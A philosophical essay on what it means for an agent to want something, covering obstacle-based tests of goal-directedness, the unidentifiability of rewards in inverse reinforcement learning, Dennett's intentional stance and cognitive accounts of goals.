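Fulda distinguishes organisms from thermostats by where their goals come from. A thermostat's goal is derivative, because people gave it one, whereas organisms determine their own. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* gives a reason to doubt that this distinction helps. Natural selection may have settled in advance how an animal responds to each kind of situation, much as an engineer settles what a robot lawnmower does. If so, the animal's goal-directed behaviour doesn't show that the animal is the source of that behaviour. The paper concludes that agency needs something more, such as weighing several goals against each other where selection has left the choice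 open. That may be right about agency, but the origin of a goal seems a poor test of wanting, since a dog that inherited its appetite still wants its dinner.

The most plausible reply is that thermostats do have a want, though a very minimal one. A thermostat can correct for open windows and cold nights, but for almost nothing else. *The Road to Wanting* points out that if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heating indefinitely without detecting the fault. A person in the same room would take off her jumper, then check the thermometer, then ring an engineer. A blog post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues lists several ways in which adaptation comes in degrees, including how fast it is, how well it works and how many kinds of change it covers. On this view wanting has no definite starting point, so the question of whether the bacterium wants anything has no yes-or-no answer.

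### Goals that do not exist

Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1959, against definitions of purpose that relate behaviour to an object or result. People and animals often seek things that aren't there. A dog digs in a flower bed for a bone that another dog has taken. It digs round the roots and starts again if we fill in the hole, but it reaches the bone in none of our layouts, so it succeeds less often than the ball.

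If we put a bone back in the flower bed, the dog finds it whether we bury it to the left or the right of the rose. It fails only when there is no bone to find. The missing bone is therefore one more circumstance in which the dog fails, and the cases where it succeeds show that it was digging for a bone.

Defining what an agent wants by its unimpeded behaviour does not work for an inventor who spends his life trying to build a perpetual motion machine. When the magnets fail he tries weights, and when his money runs out he borrows more. No arrangement of his surroundings would contain a working machine, because physics rules one out. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for a utility function it can't affect, so by that measure the inventor is not directed towards perpetual motion at all.

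A man trying to build a perpetual motion machine seems to want the machine itself, rather than something he does achieve, such as continuing the search. He would be overjoyed to finish, and he would stop if someone persuaded him that the machine was impossible. Stalnaker's theory handles this case better than treating the search as his goal, because it identifies what he wants by what his actions would bring about if his beliefs were true, although his beliefs may be too inconsistent to all be true together. Either way, his beliefs about machines connect his behaviour with perpetual motion. His response to obstacles shows that he wants something, but for goals like his, it can't show what he wants.

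### Plans without wants

Critics of Soares pointed out that a language model can produce plans for reaching X without wanting X. When asked how to get X, it suggests a route, and if told that the route is blocked, it suggests another. If that counts as wanting, the model wants X. But it does just as well when asked how to get Y, so anyone can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. The critics' main concern was that arguments about the dangers of AI need wants that people can't control or test so easily, and that "want" had acquired two meanings.

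One answer is to draw the agent's boundary more widely. The model alone only writes text, but someone can connect it to a program that carries out its suggestions, reports the results and prompts it for the next step. The combined system does keep turning back towards X. This answer seems right, and it shows that whether the agent turns back towards X can depend on whether the agent includes the program. It does not answer the critics' point about the model alone.

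Soares's defenders also distinguish planning for X without wanting *X* from planning for X without wanting *anything*. They agree that a person can work out how to burn down a house without wanting to burn one down. But she does so because she wants something else, perhaps to write a convincing novel. A system that answers very hard questions may likewise have some goal, though probably not the one in the question.

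A taxi driver gets round every closed road on the way to the station, but she has no wish of her own to be there, and would have gone to the airport if her passenger had asked. To find out what she wants, we have to obstruct something other than the route. If the passenger says he won't pay, she stops the car. Similarly, a chess program finds a way to win against almost any defence, but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. With the language model, an obstacle *described in the question* tests only how well it plans. To find out whether it wants to answer, we would have to interfere with its answering, for example by cutting it off halfway, and see whether it does anything about it.

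The defenders have shown that a planner *may* want something other than X, but the test gives no reason to think that every planner does. The findings of Sen Sharma and colleagues are consistent with this. If the model they studied keeps reading its goal from the instructions, the goal lasts only as long as the instructions do. The taxi driver's interest in the station likewise ends when the passenger gets out. But she has wants that explain why she took the passenger, and the experiments don't show whether the model has any such wants.

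### What is left of the unimpeded case

Even when responses to obstacles are the main evidence, we need the baseline to identify an obstacle. The walker's route counts as a detour only by comparison with the route she takes on a clear slope. Any circumstances in which she reaches the road can serve as the baseline, so we no longer have to find the one situation in which nothing interferes with anything she wants.

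Very weak wants, too, appear only when nothing is in the way. A man would eat a biscuit if the plate were beside him, but he wouldn't cross the room for one. Any obstacle stops him, just as the fence stops the ball. He still wants the biscuit a little, but if we counted something as a want only when the agent pursued it despite obstacles, we would have to say that he doesn't.

Animals that are bad at getting round obstacles raise a similar difficulty. A hen may run up and down behind a short wire fence with grain on the other side and never go round the end. If the fence is removed, she goes straight to the grain. At the fence she behaves more like James's filings than like Romeo, but it would be unfair to conclude that she doesn't want to eat. Her behaviour when the path is clear is good evidence that she wants the grain, and her failure at the fence is evidence of how clever she is.

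Obstacles can even hide a difference between two people's goals that would show if nothing were in the way. For example, two people are going up a mountain, and one wants to reach the top while the other wants to climb. If a landslide has closed the footpath, both go up the rock face. If the footpath is open, only the person who wants to climb goes up the rock face.

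## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

The two people on the mountain behave alike while the footpath is closed and differently once it is open. This suggests that we could find out what anyone wants by recording what they would do in every possible circumstance, so that we know f(s, e) for every e and not only e₀. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued that even this would not be enough, because people often act irrationally. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

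### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as having two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those numbers into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do. The planner contains all of the person's skill, and also her biases, blunders and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if

p(R) = π

We can observe only π. Suppose a café always offers two of three drinks, and Vera takes tea whenever there is any and otherwise coffee. Here are three pairs that fit:

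| On offer | Best planner (tea 2, coffee 1, water 0) | Worst planner (tea −2, coffee −1, water 0) | Fixed planner (any rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea, as 2 is more than 1 | Tea, as −2 is less than −1 | Tea |
| Tea or water | Tea, as 2 is more than 0 | Tea, as −2 is less than 0 | Tea |
| Coffee or water | Coffee, as 1 is more than 0 | Coffee, as −1 is less than 0 | Coffee |

If Vera uses the best planner, which picks the drink with the highest reward, she likes tea most. If she uses the worst planner, which picks the drink with the lowest reward, she likes tea least and is very bad at getting what she wants. If she uses the fixed planner, which ignores the rewards and follows the rule "tea if there is any, otherwise coffee", she might want water most, or want nothing at all.

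For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy regardless of the rewards. So the record of what Vera would do does not rule out any reward function. We can also reverse any pair that fits. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair fits the same behaviour.

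A man loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday. He may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to win and play well enough to make his losses look real. Economists who infer "revealed preferences" from people's choices assume that people choose rationally, which would imply that he wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

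The planner also affects what counts as interference. Suppose a drug makes Vera take water whenever it is on offer. At least two pairs fit a full record of her behaviour, including what she does on the drug. In one, she is rational throughout and the drug changes her rewards. In the other, she likes tea best throughout and the drug stops her planner from working. We would have to choose between these pairs before we could say whether e₀ should exclude the drug, and we can't do that from her behaviour alone.

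### Why the simplest description does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Philosophers call this rule Occam's razor. We might hope that it would exclude the strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. This length depends on the programming language, so they assumed a reasonable one, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Their argument goes roughly like this:

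1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the rewards. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The fixed planner with all rewards set to zero is just the program for the policy with a few symbols added. It is therefore about as short as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair also has to describe the person's mistakes, so it is probably longer.
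4. If we choose the shortest pair, we will therefore probably not choose the realistic one.

The anchoring bias illustrates the third step. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair would have to specify the size of this mistake for each product. The fixed planner would produce the same purchases, but none of them would count as a mistake.

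This third step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A realistic pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. The shortest way to generate the behaviour might be to simulate somebody with particular desires and biases, in which case the realistic pair would be the shortest after all. A similar argument would imply that simplicity does not favour the real laws of physics, since we could describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning followed by a single "law" that everything happens exactly as it did. But if the shortest way to write that law is to state the real laws and work out their consequences, it is slightly longer than the real laws, and simplicity still favours them.

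The worst planner is a more serious problem. Reversing a realistic pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is almost the same length, however long the original is. A physicist could also put two minus signs into a law, but she would not care, since her predictions would stay the same. With Vera, the signs determine whether we conclude that she loves tea or hates it. The unreversed pair may be shorter by a symbol or two, but another reasonable language might remove that advantage.

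Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone. For example, we assume that somebody who goes red in the face and shouts is angry, not delighted. People must share many such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and their judgements often agree.

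People do not share all of their normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If we need normative assumptions to identify what an agent wants, the answer may therefore depend on whose assumptions we use and when we ask those people.

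### What changing the surroundings can settle

If we already know how an agent's choices depend on its rewards, we can rule out the worst planner and the fixed planner. Many researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume this knowledge and ask what is still uncertain. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh observed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that infinitely many reward functions may fit one policy in a fixed environment. For instance, a reward function that gives every action the same reward makes every action optimal, so it fits anything a rational agent does.

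Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit for one kind of planner. It chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but it sometimes chooses the worse ones too. An action's value includes its immediate reward and whatever the agent can expect afterwards. A reward function fits such an agent's policy if and only if it has the form

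R(x, a) = λ log π(a | x) + v(x) − γ Σ T(x′ | x, a) v(x′)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation x, and T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that this action leads to situation x′. The sum is over all situations x′. The number λ measures how random the agent's choices are, and γ measures how much it cares about the future. The uncertainty comes from v, which can assign any number to each situation. If there are three situations with two actions in each, the reward function consists of six numbers. The policy has only three independent probabilities, so three of the six numbers remain free.

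A simple example shows what this means. Nadia can leave work along the canal, which takes her to a bakery, or along the high street, which takes her to a chemist. She takes the canal on 88% of evenings. Let c be how much more she likes the canal walk than the high street, and b how much more she likes ending up at the bakery than at the chemist. If λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, her choices tell us that

c + 0.9b = 2

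because the natural logarithm of 88/12 is about 2. She may care only about the walk (c = 2, b = 0), or she may loathe the canal and adore the bakery (c = −7, b = 10). Now the two shops swap premises, and she takes the canal on only 17% of evenings. This gives a second equation,

c − 0.9b = −1.6

The two together have one solution, c = 0.2 and b = 2, so she was going mainly for the bakery.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Observing an agent in two environments identifies its reward function, up to the addition of a constant, under these conditions:

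- The agent chooses in the way described above, and we know λ.
- We know its whole policy in both environments, the value of γ in each, and where each action leads.
- The agent has the same reward function in both.
- The environments differ enough in γ or in where actions lead. More exactly, if w(x) − γ Σ T(x′ | x, a) w(x′) in one environment equals the same expression with another function w̃ in the other, for every x and a, then w or w̃ must be constant.

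The constant does not matter, since adding the same number to every reward changes no choices. Amin and Singh's agents always chose the best action, so the scale of their rewards remained unknown too. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer it slightly or enormously. If we know how careless she is, and she sometimes chooses coffee, we can infer from how often she does so how much she prefers tea.

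A deadline can sometimes substitute for observing the agent in a second environment. When little time is left, the agent's choices depend less on the future and more on what it wants now, so the change in its behaviour gives information about its goals. Cao and colleagues showed that this information is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant if rewards don't change over time and we know the final payoff. The agent must also be able to reach every situation in the same number of steps, and its possible actions must differ enough in how long they lead it to spend in each situation.

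Another ambiguity remains however we change where actions lead. Suppose Nadia receives a bonus whenever she arrives somewhere and pays back the equivalent amount when she leaves. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding payments of this kind never changes an agent's best policy. The theorem about two environments does not cover these payments because it applies only to rewards that depend on the situation and the action, not on where the action leads.

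These results are encouraging for learning about wants from behaviour, but they do not support W(s) as it stands. Its baseline e₀ is a single environment, so W(s) would show Nadia walking along the canal to the bakery without showing whether she wanted the canal or the bakery. A set of baselines would do better. Even so, if Nadia tends to choose what she likes *least*, we have to replace c and b with −c and −b in both equations. The values c = −0.2 and b = −2 then fit her choices perfectly, and we could not exclude this possibility however often we moved the bakery.

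Later work separates these two problems. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) combines the planner and the environment into a "behavioural model", a function from rewards to policies. It describes what we cannot learn about the rewards as the set of changes to them that leave the policy the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also analysed what happens if the behavioural model is wrong. They think it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the relationship between human preferences and human behaviour. So we should not expect the first condition to hold exactly for people, and it matters how wrong our model can be before the rewards we infer are badly wrong.

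### Wants as an interpretation

Armstrong distinguishes what a system does (its outputs) from what it is (the algorithm it follows). He thinks what it wants is an interpretation of these facts. No part of Vera's algorithm is marked "wants", so an interpreter has to rewrite it as a general procedure with a gap in it, such as "take the best drink", and something to fill the gap, such as "tea is best". The same algorithm can be rewritten in many ways.

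This view is consistent with the mathematics, and it doesn't make wants completely arbitrary. An interpretation is still wrong if it predicts that Vera will take water, and an interpretation may also conflict with normative assumptions that nearly everyone shares.

However, the interpreter also has wants, because she chooses an interpretation for some purpose, such as buying Vera a present. If her own wants are an interpretation too, then someone has to interpret her, and so on. Armstrong could reply that she can begin with the rough understanding she already has of herself and improve it. This is probably good enough in practice, but it does not explain why Vera's love of tea seems to be a fact about Vera, which would have been true even if nobody had tried to interpret her.

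### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett judges an interpretation by how well it predicts. In his method, as jbkjr (2021) explains in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, we treat a system as rational, decide what it ought to believe given its experience and what it ought to desire given its nature, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, if people in a pub are discussing AI while a television shows football, we would expect those who care about football to know the score and those who care about AI to know who said what.

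Dennett contrasts this intentional stance with predicting a system's behaviour from physics or from what somebody designed it to do. How well each method works for a given observer is objective. But if assuming that Vera loves tea predicts her behaviour very well, there is no further fact about whether she *really* loves it. A Martian who could calculate her every movement from physics might not need the idea that she wants anything.

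This method excludes the worst planner, because we start by assuming that Vera is rational and treat her as less rational only when we can't explain her behaviour otherwise. But that starting point is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. Dennett makes another when he lists the desires to attribute to people first, which include survival, food, comfort and entertainment.

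We know which desires to expect in people because we are people. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that Dennett's intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. He says we have much less idea what to assume about a neural network with a trillion parameters than about familiar artefacts. This seems a strong objection to taking the intentional stance towards unfamiliar minds, but not towards Vera.

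Rohin Shah raised a related problem in a comment on jbkjr's post. Even if the stance has predicted a system's behaviour well in every circumstance so far, that does not explain why it should keep working in very different ones. jbkjr replied that we could require a model that also works in new circumstances, and agreed that building one would take further assumptions about how the system works inside.

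Another commenter, Chris Leong, imagined a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. A full record of the ball's behaviour would show that it is not an agent, since it would lie still without the magnet. But such a record would not help distinguish two agents that behave alike in every circumstance and work differently inside.

### Looking inside the agent

Ngo argues that we have to study how a system thinks, especially if it pursues a goal without always taking the best actions. He calls definitions based on how a system thinks "cognitive". He starts from a definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which an optimizer searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

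Ngo then lists six traits that a goal-directed system has to some degree. It understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, and chooses between them by their outcomes. It takes account of effects distant in space or time, works as a unit, and changes its plans when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator has a little of the third, choosing by outcomes, since it sends drivers a different way when there is traffic.

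Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent could help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing as if he had those cards. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that she will. These opposite goals both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

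That works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might contain something else, and nothing in a human brain has a label. Ngo himself finds explicit representation a tricky idea, and asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Suppose two parts of a brain respond to the senses, and both influence a third part that selects actions. We could label the first "beliefs" and the second "desires", or the other way round. We can narrow the choice by assuming that desires change more slowly than beliefs, but then we are adding assumptions again.

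If we looked inside Vera's brain and found that it compares the drinks before she picks one, we could rule out the fixed planner as an account of how she works, which her choices alone do not let us do. The worst planner is harder to rule out. We might find cells that fire faster for tea than for water, but we would still have to decide whether fast firing means that she likes the drink or dislikes it. If the same cells fire when she smiles, we will say that she likes it, because we assume, very reasonably but without evidence from her brain, that people smile at things they like.

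### Hidden, unendorsed and provisional wants

A goal that fits all of an agent's behaviour may still leave out much of what we mean when we say a person wants something. Benson-Tilsen lists many forms that human wanting can take, and unimpeded behaviour would reveal some better than others.

The definition is quite good at revealing hidden wants. A man may want to overthrow his government but keep quiet because it persecutes rebels. If we count the police as the interference, then at e₀ he prints leaflets. Behaviour can also reveal wants that people hide from themselves, as when a man enjoys mocking a rival but does not think of himself as a mocker. A swindler's wants are harder to identify, because he pretends to want to work with his business partner and behaves impeccably for two years, until there is enough money to be worth stealing. If we stop watching after one year, we will get his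 wants wrong, and we cannot know beforehand how long to watch.

*Unendorsed* wants, such as a shy woman's wish to avoid talking to people, raise the same problem as the addict's craving. The shy woman and a woman who is happy to be unsociable both spend a free evening at home, and we would have to offer each a cure for shyness to tell them apart.

Inconsistent wants can affect behaviour, but we may not recognize them. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is wanting both to have the highest status and to spend time with people of higher status. Someone like this might work his way up to president of his club, find that nobody there is above him, and leave for a more prestigious one. No situation would satisfy him, so we can't identify his wants by seeing where he stops. His behaviour also fits the consistent goal of always rising in status.

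Benson-Tilsen calls a want *provisional* if its holder should treat it as open to revision. Two students apply to medical school, and both faint at the sight of blood in their first week. One reconsiders and the other carries on. A baseline that includes the blood would show how each student treats her want, but not whether the second student ought to have reconsidered.

The definition has most trouble with the expectation that a deep want will persist as a person learns and changes. Two women spend their weekends at a food bank because they want nobody in their town to go hungry. After a course in economics, one starts campaigning for higher benefits, and the other loses interest. Before the course, W(s) could be the same for both. The course changes s, so what each woman does afterwards shows what she wants in her new state. We could extend the baseline to include the course, but a different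 course might have kept the second woman at the food bank, so we would have to decide which course counts as no interference.

We also couldn't tell from the longer record what the second woman had wanted. She may have cared about hunger and then stopped caring. Or she may have wanted all along to be useful, and learned something that convinced her the food bank was not the place for it. Her weekends before and after the course fit both explanations.
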